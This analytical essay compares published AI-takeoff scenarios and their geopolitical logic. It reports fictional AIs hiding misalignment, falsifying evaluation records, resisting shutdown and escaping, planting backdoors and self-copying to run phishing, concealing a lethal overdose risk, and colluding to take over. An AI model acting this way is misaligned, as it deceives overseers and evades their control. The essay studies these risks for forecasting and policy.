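The leading American company's superhuman coder, SuperCoder-1, also turns out to roughly match the company's median researcher in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. The company had been using 20 million of its 400 million H100-equivalents for its own research. It now uses 100 million to run SuperCoder-1, and a month later an improved version matches the best human researchers.

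Chinese spies can supply the algorithms and code, but China cannot easily repeat the training, which took more than six months and used huge amounts of user data. The weights are also hard to steal at first, because the company guards them well where it develops its models. China would have to wait until the company deploys the model in data centres around the world, many of which Chinese spies have already compromised.

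In April 2033 the company has SuperCoder-1.6, which has better research taste than any human. Like the previous version, it is misaligned and hides this. Researchers collect plenty of evidence of the misalignment, but they still get good work out of the models by keeping them under tight control. That work produces "brain-like" algorithms, which learn about 1,000 times more efficiently from data.

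The company does not let SuperCoder-1.6 work directly on training the next model. It waits about two months while it tries to learn how to make that model love humans. By July it fears that competitors have discovered or stolen the same algorithms, since two other American companies are only about two months behind, so it starts training the model. By the end of the summer it has superintelligence.

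The new model, Brain-Like-1, does love humans at first. It transforms the economy and makes death avoidable, then loses interest in people and spreads through space. About a century later, it consumes the Earth as well.

Kokotajlo found this ending unconvincing and suggested a different mechanism, which Dean published with the story. AI that learns from very little data may also have unstable goals, just as people can change permanently because of the books they read or the opinions of people they admire. Within a year, the AIs could go through the equivalent of a century of their own cultural development and end up with quite different values. Partway through, they would realise this was happening and decide not to tell anyone.

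This branch has no war and no attempt at a deal. Yet under the bargaining model, a preventive attack should be most tempting here, because so much power shifts in a few months. China considers stealing the weights and otherwise does very little. Perhaps its leaders do not understand in time what is happening, since even the American government knows little about the company's work. But Dean does not give this explanation, so the peace in this branch is poor evidence that a fast takeoff would be peaceful.

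### The slow branch: talks, sabotage and surrender

In the slow branch, the leading company instead finds, in early 2033, an efficient way for AI to learn on the job. Each deployed copy learns from its own work, and the company can combine what all the copies have learned. Progress now depends on how widely a country can deploy its AI. Chinese spies report the method first, and within a few months several other companies in both countries invent it independently.

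Dean then describes two years of growing conflict:

- In late 2033, the American and Chinese governments hold a summit. They agree to keep humans involved in the use of military AI and to ban some applications of AI in biology and chemistry. Both break the agreement in secret, and both know from their spies that the other is cheating.
- In early 2034, China takes the lead in AI chip production. Each country's AI is approaching the research taste of the best tenth of researchers at AI companies.
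- In late 2034, the United States expects to lose the race and takes less care to hide its sabotage. It carries out cyberattacks for several months before China discovers many of them. China blockades Taiwan and uses its own, better-placed spies to retaliate. The United States has already moved much of its chip production home, but the blockade still cuts its supply of new AI chips by 40%. China builds a superhuman AI researcher around this time.
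- In April 2035, China has AI that is far better at research than any human. This AI spends about two months on research, half of it on alignment, and designs a very cheap superintelligence, which China finishes training in June. The United States is four months behind. It attacks data centres inside China with smuggled drones and military robots but cannot stop the training.
- In late 2035, the superintelligence directs nearly a billion Chinese robots, and China's compute and its numbers of robots and drones double every month. It also sabotages American attempts to train a rival. The United States threatens physical strikes, finds that China can now shoot down even intercontinental nuclear missiles, and surrenders.

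China then keeps about 90% of the galaxies it can reach (95% in the summary) and gives the rest to other peoples, and everyone gets some basic rights. Kokotajlo called this ending plausible and perhaps the most likely, but he was quite worried about much worse ones. Dean agreed.

Dean's summary and full text describe the conflict differently. In the summary, about a year of sabotage escalates into a war fought largely by drones and robots, which China wins because its industry grows faster. In the full text, the United States gives up before any general war begins, though many governments would treat the blockade and attacks on data centres in that version as acts of war. Neither version involves a nuclear exchange.

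The 2033 agreement restricts only certain uses of AI, so it would not have slowed the race even if both governments had kept it. Each government learns from its spies that the other is cheating, which is what verification is meant to reveal, but the deal still fails because neither uses the knowledge to enforce it. Dean himself calls the situation very stupid. A slow takeoff does not make it inevitable, and two governments that knew this much about each other could have tried again the following year.

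### More time for alignment, and more time for conflict

The two branches suggest that a slow takeoff gives researchers time to learn how to control AI, but also gives the trailing country time to overtake its rival and the rival time to resist.

Dean thinks the United States would probably win a fast takeoff because it would start with more compute. He also thinks the speed would make it harder to keep control of the AI. In a slow takeoff, China would have time to catch up in chips and use its larger numbers of robots and workers, while researchers would have more time to solve alignment. He stresses that he does not think China is inherently more likely than the United States to prevent an AI takeover.

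These links are only tendencies. If takeoff were slow and American chip production kept pace with China's, researchers would still have the extra time, but the United States would have less reason to begin sabotaging China so openly. Dean's revision of the lithography timetable makes this combination more likely than his story suggests.

The benefit for alignment also depends on AI remaining similar enough for old research to apply. Safety researchers have a setback in both branches in 2028, when models stop reasoning in readable text. But in the slow branch, AI still uses the same kind of neural network in 2035, so China can draw on a decade of safety research. Its researchers can detect scheming during training and steer the model away from it. In the fast branch, the company has only a couple of months to learn how to align a new kind of AI. China takes a similar gamble at the end, when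 its AI proposes a new design and argues that the existing safety methods should still work. If the AI had been wrong, two years of slower progress might not have prevented a disaster.

The conflict in the slow branch fits the logic of preventive attack, with the United States in the position China held in AI 2027. For most of the story, power shifts gradually. Chinese chip output doubles each year while Western output grows 1.6-fold, so China gains about 25% a year on the West. In Fearon's model, China could often compensate the United States for a shift this gradual.

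The shift becomes sudden in 2035. If two economies follow the same path and double every month, the one four months behind is a sixteenth the size of the other. The final months of a takeoff that lasts more than two years can therefore still be as dangerous as those in AI 2027. The earlier, slower years help prevent war only if governments use them to reach a deal that can last through those final months.

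### Would the United States have to surrender?

Another commenter on *A 2032 Takeoff Story* thought China wins too easily. AI may make some extremely destructive weapons cheap, and a losing state would need only a few that its rival could not stop. The United States in the story has its own very capable AI, so it could develop such weapons and threaten to retaliate with them. China would need a reliable defence against every one. The commenter compared this to 1994, when the United States was far stronger than North Korea but did not attack it, because North Korean artillery could have destroyed Seoul. North Korea used the time it gained to build nuclear weapons.

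In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Felix Choussat gives a reason to expect such weapons. The main obstacle to building some weapons of mass destruction is expertise rather than materials or factories, and AI could provide that expertise. A government unable to get a weapon it could aim might even build one that would endanger everyone, purely as a deterrent.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. In *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, Choussat considers three ways in which a state with better AI might overcome it:

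- It could destroy the rival's nuclear forces first. Like Fearon, Choussat doubts that an attacker could be sure enough of success to take the risk.
- It could block the retaliation. By Choussat's figures, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile reliably. Missile defences also take years to build and do nothing against smuggled weapons.
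- It could weaken the rival gradually, through demands and covert attacks that never quite provoke a nuclear response. The difficulty is that nobody can predict which demand would go too far.

Choussat concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China even if it reached AGI first, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its deterrent. He expects Russia's position to erode over time because it has almost no AI industry, even though it has far more warheads than China.

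By the same reasoning, the United States should still be able to deter China in Dean's slow branch. It has a large nuclear arsenal and its own AI industry, and it has been delayed by only four months. It has also just smuggled drones and robots into China, so a missile shield would not make Chinese cities safe.

Dean's ending depends on how fast China can build. Choussat cites three years as a generous estimate for completing Golden Dome, the American missile defence project. If Chinese industry really doubles every month, its capacity grows 64-fold in six months, and a shield might take months instead of years. If it grows more slowly, the United States would probably keep its deterrent. The story would end in a stand-off between two countries with superintelligence, and both would have a strong reason to negotiate.

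In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Carnegie scholars Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued, much as Fearon does, that nuclear weapons limit what a rival can demand. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could change this by allowing one power to disarm another. This argument makes Dean's ending easier to believe.

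Deterrence may also work less well against AI than against people. A reader of Choussat's essay pointed out that AI systems can survive as backups, so a misaligned AI might accept losing 99% of its own side to eliminate its enemy. Choussat agreed that anyone who cares mainly about the long-term future would attack with a smaller advantage. He also worried that governments would care less about protecting their citizens once robots and AI did all the work. In Dean's slow branch, though, China's leaders remain in charge of an aligned AI and still have cities to lose.

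### Slow progress without a reversal

The blogger L Rudolf L wrote *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* shortly before AI 2027 came out, and readers were already discussing it in March 2025, so its forecast is independent of AI 2027. Scott Alexander said it depicts an extremely slow takeoff and assumes people will solve alignment.

In this scenario, an AI company has superhuman AI for coding, mathematics and much of AI research as early as 2028. But further progress requires expensive experiments, and the AI's research taste is not vastly better than that of humans. Robots improve slowly because they need data from the real world, and regulations and office politics delay the use of AI elsewhere. Around 2030, AI is still only about as good as humans at long tasks with no clear measure of success.

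The United States and China become the only two powers that matter, and they do not fight on Earth. China postpones the question of Taiwan until the mid-2030s because it expects the United States to care less once it no longer needs Taiwanese chips. They come closest to war in 2037, when each launches weapons at the other's uninhabited bases on Mars. AI diplomats agree on how to divide the solar system while the weapons are still on their way, and both sides let the weapons fly past their targets.

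In L Rudolf L's scenario, the United States has a working defence against intercontinental missiles by 2034. Unlike China in Dean's story, it does not use this defence to force its rival to surrender. One likely reason is that the two countries' robot industries take off at about the same time, so neither gets far enough ahead to dictate terms. Both governments are also more concerned with their own affairs than the Cold War superpowers were. L Rudolf L chose these conditions, but they show that a slow takeoff need not let one power overtake the other.

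Humans still lose most of their control. The AIs do what people ask, but by 2040 they make nearly all important decisions, and the people who officially own the robot economy no longer understand it. Governments spend little on citizens whose work they do not need. One commenter on *A 2032 Takeoff Story* thought Dean's world could develop in much the same way if AI gradually became better at learning on the job, instead of gaining that ability in 2033. Governments would then have no obvious moment to act before it was too late.

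In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, war breaks out even though AI progress slows. The United States loses most of its supply of Taiwanese chips, and by early 2026 OpenBrain is reusing old chips and developing AI more slowly, as safety advocates had wanted. It can slow down because no competitor is about to gain more compute. China is also short of compute, and in late 2026 it invades Taiwan.

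## What happens if several companies reach superhuman AI together?

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Steven Veld's early 2026 scenario for the AI Futures Project, keeps AI 2027's fast takeoff but has three American companies approach superhuman AI almost together. A misaligned AI spreads around the world, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war before a treaty ends the crisis. At the end of the scenario, humans keep the Earth and a quarter of outer space.

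Veld made two deliberate changes to AI 2027. First, OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start 2027 only one month behind it. He made this change because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead when he wrote. Second, Agent-4 resists being shut down, whereas OpenBrain shuts it down fairly easily in AI 2027's slowdown ending. Kokotajlo agrees that the easy shutdown was a flaw. The story still takes place in 2027, but Veld thinks much the same would happen in 2030 or 2035 if takeoff were as fast.

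Holding takeoff fixed makes the effect of the extra companies easier to see, but doesn't isolate it completely. An AI that fights back would cause trouble even if there were only one company. Veld also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and the AIs better at persuasion. He wrote the scenario at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and it describes what he considers most likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events but agree only that they are at least plausible.

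### Three companies and a hospital accident

In early 2027 the three companies compete for customers and investors. DeepCent, the Chinese company, is more than six months behind until Chinese hackers steal OpenBrain's Agent-2. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph then switch to "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers instead of readable text. This makes the models more capable and much harder to monitor. Elaris, which values its reputation for reliability, keeps using readable text for longer.

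The companies need money for chips and energy, so they release powerful agents early. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medication. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Its records show that it had identified the risk of an overdose and didn't tell the engineers. It acted this way because its training had rewarded speed, not because it had a hostile plan.

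The deaths set off protests in several states. Congress makes the companies give their model weights to the Department of Energy for security testing and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, while Elaris devotes 7% and OpenBrain 3%. NeuroMorph's research helps Elaris build Elara-3, which reasons in neuralese but still turns out to be aligned.

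Agent-4 appears at OpenBrain in September. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its real goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and allies with Deep-1, DeepCent's own misaligned AI. In October a memo about Agent-4 leaks, as in AI 2027, and NeuroMorph agrees to merge into Elaris.

### Two AIs test each other

The President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to evaluate each other's alignment. They run hundreds of tests in a week, including some that no human team could have designed alone. Elara-3 grows confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. Human experts find the results ambiguous and conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4.

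The second company's model, Elara-3, provides evidence that humans could not have gathered themselves. The United States also loses less from the shutdown because it still has a strong model to build on. In AI 2027, the people who want to stop using Agent-4 have no comparable replacement.

The United States still falls behind China. Deep-1 has learned so much from Agent-4 that DeepCent renames it Deep-2. It also persuades most Chinese experts that the Americans shut Agent-4 down for refusing to serve their ambitions. DeepCent stops running Agent-4 as a precaution, but Agent-4 escapes, and more than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India, Brazil, Pakistan and Iran, start using it. These governments fear that an American superintelligence would reduce them to client states, and Agent-4 promises to keep them level with the United States for a while.

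The President uses the Defense Production Act to move most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. To win over other countries, the United States sets aside 15% of its AI compute for those that let American inspectors search their large data centres for Agent-4, and opens its own data centres to foreign inspectors. Its closest allies also get votes on a few major decisions, including any that could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. Countries that host Agent-4 face trade restrictions and the expulsion of their diplomats.

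The close allies accept, but the governments that want Agent-4 refuse, because borrowed compute would leave them dependent on the United States. Their objection is reasonable, since the offer includes access to the current Elara-3 but doesn't guarantee access to later models, and they are worried about being weak in the future. The inspections also depend on a method of recognising Agent-4 that Agent-4 cannot defeat, and Veld is very unsure that anyone would have one by then.

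### The strike and the American reply

On 4 December 2027, Iranian drones hit a large Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls the attack defensive and threatens more attacks until the United States halts its AI progress. Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but does not escalate further.

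By this time America has narrowly regained the lead, and its leaders are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 advises against it. It argues that dismissing such threats might normally be rational, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 are influencing the governments that make them, and these AIs don't fear retaliation as humans do. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have been hoping for a wider war, which would give them a chance to take over. American restraint makes that war less likely, so the two AIs propose a deal instead.

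The three American companies start the year as rivals, which should make an attack on any one of them less worthwhile. By the end of the year, most of their compute is in one project, which helps America catch up with China but also gives America's enemies a single target.

Other forms of sabotage achieve little in the story. Replying to readers on the AI Futures Project's blog, Veld said he had estimated that cyberattacks, including ones that ruin chips, would slow AI progress by about 10%, compared with 40% for China in AI 2027. One reader thought attackers could do far more by also targeting power supplies and employees. If so, governments could delay a rival considerably before resorting to drones, though the rival might retaliate sooner.

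### Why the weaker side gets three-quarters of space

Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war. They have conventional and biological weapons but no access to any country's nuclear command systems, and shortly before the strike they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world. Yet Deep-2 gets 50% of space and Agent-4 gets 25%, while Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any government that hosts Agent-4.

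Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about the Earth, but Elara-3, on the other side, wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. Elara-3 is also risk-averse, like the people it represents, and would rather accept a small share of space than risk losing everything.

A simple calculation shows what the American side must value for the deal to make sense. Let E be the value it places on the Earth and everyone living there, S the value of all of space, and D the harm done by a war. If the war carries a 10% chance of losing everything, the deal is better when

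E + 0.25S > 0.9(E + S) − D, which simplifies to 0.1E + D > 0.65S.

Even if the war did no other harm, the deal would be worth taking for anyone who values the Earth more than 6.5 times as much as the rest of the universe, as most voters probably do. But someone who cares mainly about the people who might one day live in other galaxies would think it a terrible deal.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 could expect to get about 10% of space by fighting, so they should accept any deal that gives them more. Many other divisions would therefore have left both sides better off than war. Veld gives good reasons for the AIs to get more than their strength would justify, but nothing in the story's logic requires 75%.

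Agent-4 and Deep-2's threat to attack is believable because they will soon lose the power to carry it out. The United States has far more compute, and Elara-3 will eventually outgrow them. They are in the position of Fearon's declining state, which has a reason to fight before it weakens. A reader asked why they would reveal their hidden weapons to Elara-3 during the talks. Veld answered that they would attack at once if the talks failed, so Elara-3 would have no time to use the information.

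In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is in a much weaker position, and the American AI keeps most of space. Humans do worse in Veld's scenario because Elara-3 is barely ahead when the bargaining starts.

### Enforcing the deal

The United States cannot compensate Agent-4 and Deep-2 in advance, as Fearon's rising state often can, because the compensation would be galaxies, which nobody can hand over in 2027. Agent-4 and Deep-2 must instead rely on a promise from an AI that will soon be able to break it. The American side also has reason to distrust its opponents, who could use a pause to build more weapons.

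Agent-4 and Deep-2 had faced a smaller version of this problem in October. Each would have liked to cooperate for a while and then seize power alone. To prevent this, they mixed their copies throughout DeepCent's work so that neither could succeed without the other. Veld thinks Deep-1 accepted because it expected to lose to the Americans anyway and because Agent-4 refused to give it partial help. He admits that a more gradual merger would have been more rational.

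Interdependence of this kind won't work between Elara-3 and its opponents, because Elara-3 may soon need nothing from them. They agree to have an AI enforce the treaty, but the chips that will run that AI take nearly a year to make. Until then, the treaty relies on measures that inspectors can check directly. Governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. The United States also carries out mass surveillance to stop Agent-4 from adding to its biological weapons.

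The shutdown leaves 10% of the world's AI compute running. Customers had been using 13%, so the remaining compute can support at most about three-quarters of previous customer use. Companies ration access and withdraw their best models, and some people fear a complete economic collapse.

It may not be strict enough either. Intelligence agencies can only hope that hidden compute stays below 5% of the total. That would be half the amount running legally, and its owners could still connect the hidden chips for training. A project running at one-twentieth of the speed OpenBrain reaches in September 2027 in the original story would still make more than two and a half years of ordinary progress in a year. Veld adds that the inspection methods work in the story only because people invested in them beforehand.

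Tamper-resistant monitoring devices later make it safe to reconnect the chips. By the end of 2028, most of the world's AI chips run Consensus-1, the treaty-enforcing AI that Veld borrowed from AI 2027. A speed limit on AI research has replaced the ban. Veld compares Consensus-1 to a government that people accept because they fear theft by their neighbours and want a stronger power to punish it.

Most governments know that Consensus-1 will enforce an arms control treaty, but only the White House knows that it will also divide space among the AIs. Veld expects other countries to sign despite their suspicions, because they would otherwise face war or American domination and every powerful AI is urging them to sign. Elara-3 later helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which Agent-4 and Deep-2 have betrayed.

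In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wondered whether AIs could enforce a treaty by editing one another's weights so that they wanted to comply, and whether people using this method might lock themselves into a system they never intended.

Veld was surprised that his ending was nearly the same as AI 2027's. He tried leaving out Consensus-1 and, separately, having it protect the interests of many nations, but ran into problems both times. He can't tell whether this reflects the world or only the limits of his imagination. The similar endings are weak evidence that a real crisis would end this way, because he took the idea from AI 2027 and worked with its authors.

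### What more companies change

Veld draws three general conclusions about a close race between several companies.

The race intensifies. Each company is afraid to slow down, so it puts more compute into capabilities and less into safety, which increases the risk of catastrophe. Veld gives this effect little weight in the story because OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its compute on alignment in AI 2027. The two companies trying to catch up spend two or three times as large a share on safety as the leader does. If the race had led them to cut their safety work, Elara-3 would probably have been misaligned too.

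Companies also release powerful models sooner because they need customers and investors. Veld thinks this probably reduces the risks of losing control of AI and of a few people gaining too much power, since the public and the government learn earlier what AI can do. Alexander expected a dominant company to release few new models during takeoff and keep its computing power for research, which competition would make harder.

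The benefit depends on people reacting well to what they see. One reader of the scenario thought four deaths in a hospital would be in the news for a day, and that it would take about 10,000 deaths to change public opinion. The reader argued that even then, people would demand a general halt to AI rather than better alignment. Veld replied that the boldest measures in his story come from the President and the security agencies, who tend to act before Congress and the public. But he thinks the real response would quite likely be inadequate.

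Finally, more companies would produce more varied AIs, and Veld is unsure whether this helps. Suppose each company has a 30% chance of building an aligned AI, independently of the others. With three companies instead of one, the chance of at least one aligned AI rises from 30% to about 66%, but the chance of at least one misaligned AI also rises, from 70% to about 97%. In practice the results would be linked, because companies copy one another's methods and could share the same mistakes.

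Whether variety makes the world safer depends on whether one aligned AI can contain the misaligned ones. Veld sees advantages on each side. An aligned AI that says it is aligned is telling the truth, so its account should hold up better under examination, and humans who believe it can give it more compute. Misaligned AIs can lie, break the law, act without permission, and concentrate on whichever kind of attack is hardest to defend against. Veld thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have won in his story if Elara-3 had not overtaken them so quickly.

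He also argues that good and bad qualities tend to perpetuate themselves. An honest AI helps its developers notice when its goals begin to drift, so they can correct its successor. Governments make better decisions with a trustworthy AI adviser and steadily worse ones if they rely on Agent-4. Early success at alignment is therefore valuable, but Veld warns that other goals that emerge in training can still displace honesty.

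A participant in a Washington exercise based on AI 2027 describes a different outcome in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* After an AI openly went rogue, the players shut down every AI in the world, but this took a few months, and by then one superintelligence had escaped. Most players concluded that it would eventually beat them, and they had shut down every AI that might have fought it. In Veld's scenario, Elara-3 keeps running throughout, which may be the main reason humans have anything to bargain with.

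### Do the tabletop exercises support the story?

Veld thinks it is just as plausible that the treaty would collapse as that it would hold. If it collapsed, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would try to take over and a world war would follow. He wrote the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out.

Kokotajlo found the scenario a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, because so much upheaval happens in a few months and a grand treaty follows. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or there might have been a third world war. But he takes the scenario seriously because similar things happen quite often in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises.

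How much we can learn from a crisis simulation depends on how it works. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game with about a dozen players, in which one person was the US President and another represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI. He rolled dice to determine its values and got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace set by AI 2027.

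These rules make a rapid crisis and a rapid settlement more likely. Players have half an hour to do what would take governments months, and they don't need approval from a legislature or an army. The games can show that a leader would want a deal, but not whether officials could negotiate one before AI overtook them. Because dice decide whether the AI is misaligned, the number of games with a misaligned AI is not evidence of how often real AI would be misaligned. Adler also points out that a human player's plans are probably worse than a superintelligence's, so the games may understate what the AI could do.

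The AI Futures Project has published little about the rules of the games. A reader of *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, an appeal for software developers, asked for a fuller description because the AI 2027 website had almost none. Veld also had help with his story from people who run the games, so its resemblance to the games is unsurprising. The games are more useful for finding possibilities that planners have overlooked than for estimating how likely each one is.

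### A messier race

Soon after AI 2027 came out, Max Harms argued that there would be several close competitors. His response, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but gives only his own views. He expects slightly slower progress than in AI 2027 and thinks humans will most likely lose control in 2028 instead of late 2027. He also expects fiercer competition, weaker security, less concern for safety and more chaos.

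Harms doubts that any company could stay far ahead. Researchers change jobs and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal ideas, which all helps rivals catch up. He agrees with Veld that companies will keep releasing models to attract staff and investors but, unlike Veld, doesn't think the releases will do much to make people pay attention. He predicts that in the summer of 2027 some AI agents will lie to their operators and try to escape, and that almost nobody except alignment researchers will care.

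A divided American industry could also help China. Harms expects the Chinese government to bring its AI companies together while the American ones continue to distrust each other. He thinks China could catch up or even take the lead by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for its shortage of chips. In Veld's scenario, China needs Agent-4's help to get ahead.

Harms also anticipated Agent-4's resistance. He expected it to escape as a precaution and thought countries such as India, Russia and Saudi Arabia would happily host it in return for economic and political help. But he has little faith in the kind of settlement that follows in Veld's story. If the United States and China both paused, he expects they would cheat, and people who wanted faster progress would take models to other countries. He thinks only a global moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely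 hard to achieve.

Harms also describes a different path to war. He thinks it fairly likely that China will at least have blockaded Taiwan by August 2027, and he can imagine the fighting escalating to nuclear war. When AI Futures Project readers raised Taiwan with Veld, he agreed that an attack was plausible and considered writing a separate scenario about it. In Harms's timeline, such a war could begin months before an AI as capable as Agent-4 exists, and human governments would have to end it themselves.

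## What happens if advanced AI spreads across many nations?

If many nations had advanced AI, each would have less reason to fear that another was about to dominate. But there would be more accidents to prevent, more people able to misuse AI and more parties for any agreement to cover.

In AI 2027 and most of its alternatives, countries other than the United States and China can do little more than choose a side. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives them larger roles in five scenarios, each with two endings, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. But no scenario has a dozen countries building the best AI. AI spreads mainly through open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

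### How the scenarios were made

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The team threw out those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. It revised the stories with comments from about 20 experts but did not give probabilities.

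AI 2027 was one of the inputs. Its forecast of the leading American company's compute usually set the upper limit for each year's largest training run, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts. The two projects share several plot points, including stolen weights and rival AIs that build a joint successor, but because one drew on the other, this overlap is weak evidence that any of these events would happen.

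The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* defines two axes along which the scenarios differ. Progress is fast if AI-automated research drives it and gradual if it levels off. Development is centralised if one actor dominates and decentralised if several compete. Özcan and colleagues call the scenarios' placement on these axes approximate.

| Scenario | Speed | Initial yearly growth in largest training run | Who develops the best AI | Endings |
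|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | 2.5× | Many competing companies, some publishing their models | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | Steady | 3× | Three American companies with about 85% of the market | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Fast | 3.25× | A few American and Chinese companies | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | Fast | 3.25× | Two state-backed projects | Hot War; Multipolar World |
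| Take-off | Fastest | 3.5× | One American and one Chinese company, then others | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

Some of the results follow directly from choices the team made at the start. It ruled out an arms race in scenarios without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not treat slower AI as a security priority. The calm between the great powers in the gradual scenarios is therefore partly an assumption. The team also left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered these worlds less useful for planning, though not unlikely.

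### Plateau: a crisis without a race

In Plateau, AI companies run short of good training data, and their models learn to fool the software that grades them. American investment dries up, and one European company almost matches the leaders. By early 2027, officials no longer expect AI to give any country a decisive military advantage, and talk of an arms race fades. FrontierAI, the leading American company, then gambles on a training run with five times the compute used for any public model.

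In A Bright Winter, the gamble fails and AI shares crash, which is the only real crisis. Cheap open models spread widely, most people have time to adapt, and nobody needs a treaty to slow AI down. States do cooperate on biosecurity through a voluntary framework.

In Decentralised Mayhem, the gamble succeeds. Rivals hire FrontierAI's researchers and learn its methods, and four months later another American company, OmniAI, publishes an open-weight model that is about as good. The model has safeguards to stop people from retraining it for harmful purposes, but in December 2027 a research collective removes them without making the model any worse.

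Criminals then automate attacks on shops, logistics networks and local governments. The great powers often ignore attacks that hurt their rivals. In the worst incident, hackers take over thousands of American servers, and the authorities cause billions of dollars in damage by shutting down the infected systems.

Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so governments can only limit the damage. NATO runs a cyber defence centre around the clock, and the European Union turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force. The United States, the EU and China pass matching laws against publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This is easier than a treaty to slow AI because each government polices its own companies and can see whether the others' companies publish models.

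Plateau underestimated the AI of 2026. Its AI agents still lose track of long tasks that year, whereas the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes the AI of 2026 as highly autonomous and better than experts in some domains. But Decentralised Mayhem does not depend on slow progress. Faster progress would make the models that people download and strip of their safeguards more dangerous.

### Diplomacy: a warning, then a partial deal

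An accident that does little harm changes the course of diplomacy. FrontierAI's agent Nova had hidden backdoors in the company's systems while helping engineers improve security. In late 2027, a customer keeps telling Nova to make fast profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds one of its backdoors, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and makes about $140,000, mostly through phishing. FrontierAI, US Cyber Command and the large cloud companies then shut down the copies.

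The public is alarmed, and governments meet in Washington in 2028. They pool money for alignment research and discuss a monitoring agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the plans remain vague.

In February 2029 a second American company, EthosAI, announces that it cannot make its newest model safe enough to release. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and one success could help terrorists make a biological weapon. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one in 20 would succeed is about 64%. EthosAI asks the American and Chinese governments to ban more capable models, including those that companies use only internally.

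The two presidents agree to less than this. Neither will stop research, because each fears the other would continue in secret. Instead, both stop their companies from releasing more capable models, tighten data-centre security and ban open-weight models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. The deal is easy to verify because each government can see whether the other's companies release a model. It makes misuse less likely but barely affects the AI race, including military AI.

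The endings differ mainly in whether researchers solve alignment.

In the **Licensed Utopia** scenario, FrontierAI finds a reliable way to detect deception inside a model, and within six months researchers can prevent AI from scheming. In 2031 the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty. Companies need a licence and must accept audits and on-site inspections by the IAEA. Members review a limit on AI capabilities every year and can raise it by a supermajority. Licensed companies pay a 25% tax, which members share according to population and development needs, so even countries with no AI industry have a reason to join.

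In **Unstable Pause**, no such breakthrough comes. Models stop reasoning in readable text, and outside safety researchers can test only weaker models because companies cannot release their best ones. Diplomats consider chips that would report how they are used, but either country could secretly make unmonitored chips. In July 2031, FrontierAI's chief executive urges the new American president to reconsider the pause, and the government approves a one-year pilot in which the company's AI does research inside secure government clusters. China approves a similar pilot within days, and although both governments call the pilots confidence-building, their generals treat them as a race.

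The treaty in Licensed Utopia comes more than a year after researchers learn to prevent scheming, when governments no longer have to give up much progress to be safe. It is therefore poor evidence that governments could agree to stop before researchers knew how to prevent scheming.

### Arms Race: war or a truce nobody can check

In Arms Race, the American president brings the three leading companies into a secret project known to only about 200 people. Chinese leaders soon discover it and combine the work of China's companies. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal FrontierAI's weights. China catches up by June, but then falls behind again because it has weaker infrastructure and less practical know-how. An American cyberattack in February 2028 sets it back another month.

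Chinese leaders now expect the United States to have superhuman AI before 2029 and fear that it could neutralise their nuclear forces, which puts them in the position of Fearon's declining state. In July 2028 the Chinese president publicly offers a pause on military AI and links it to Chinese action over Taiwan. Many countries partly support the offer, and Britain and India try to arrange talks. The United States refuses because it could not verify a pause.

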